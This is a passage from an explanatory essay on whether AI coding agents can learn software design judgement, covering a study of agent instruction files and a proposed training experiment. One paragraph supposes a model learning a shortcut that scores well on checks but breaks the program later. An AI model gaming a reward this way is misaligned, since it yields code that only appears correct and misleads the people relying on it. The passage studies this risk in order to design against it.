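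The timing is another problem, because the researchers classified each project by what it contained in November 2025, at the end of the period they studied. Some teams may have written their instructions long after they adopted agents, so those files couldn't have influenced the agents' early work. The researchers acknowledge the study's limits and offer the result as a hypothesis for others to test. An experiment could avoid most of these problems by pairing similar projects, adding instructions to one project in each pair at random, and having the same agent make a long series of changes to both.

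The results for duplicated lines give reason to doubt that instruction files improve design. Duplication rose almost equally in projects with and without them, although "don't repeat yourself" is among the first rules a team would think to write down. In a wider sample that included projects that had used AI in their code editors before adopting agents, duplication rose less in projects with instructions. Any difference may therefore depend on which projects the researchers include.

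A general rule adds little for a model that can already recite the principle. The shop's file would be more useful if it included the facts that every cancellation must go through the table and that the delivery-address rule matches it only by coincidence. Neither fact is obvious from the code, and an agent starting each session from scratch could read both in seconds. But somebody has to keep the file up to date, and teams at the companies in the study never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration files after adding them. If nobody updates the shop's file, it will omit recent plans, such as the collection counter the owner thought of last month.

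Naur's objection still applies to the judgement that written rules don't cover. A file can record decisions somebody has already made, but the next request may resemble an existing rule in a way nobody foresaw. The agent still has to notice the resemblance, which is a skill rather than a fact the file could record.

### Hard to reward, or impossible to learn

Models may have done poorly on judgement so far because developers have had no good way to reward it, or because this kind of system can't acquire it. An experiment that supplied a good reward would help to tell these explanations apart.

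Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same programming tasks. They would score the first copy only on tests, and the second also on how well a separate, fixed agent made, say, ten later changes to the finished program. Both copies would then build programs in projects they hadn't seen, and the fixed agent would make further changes to each program, of kinds that hadn't come up in training. If those changes took fewer edits and caused fewer regressions in the second copy's programs, it would show that training had lacked the right reward.

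The new changes need to include cases where the usual advice is wrong. Otherwise, a model might learn to merge every pair of matching conditions, which would score well on the cancellation checks but break the shop when the delivery-address rule changed. That would be a shortcut like the ones Dziri and colleagues found in multiplication.

The experiment also needs a comparison with experienced programmers who have the same code and documents. If they designed the shop no better than the model did, the problem would be missing information, which no change to the training could supply. They would have to be new to the project, because anyone who has talked to the owner knows more than the files contain.

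A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one, because a better reward for design might improve a model's judgement even if the first one failed. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' small transformer failed to learn multiplication with standard training but learned it with a different kind of training.
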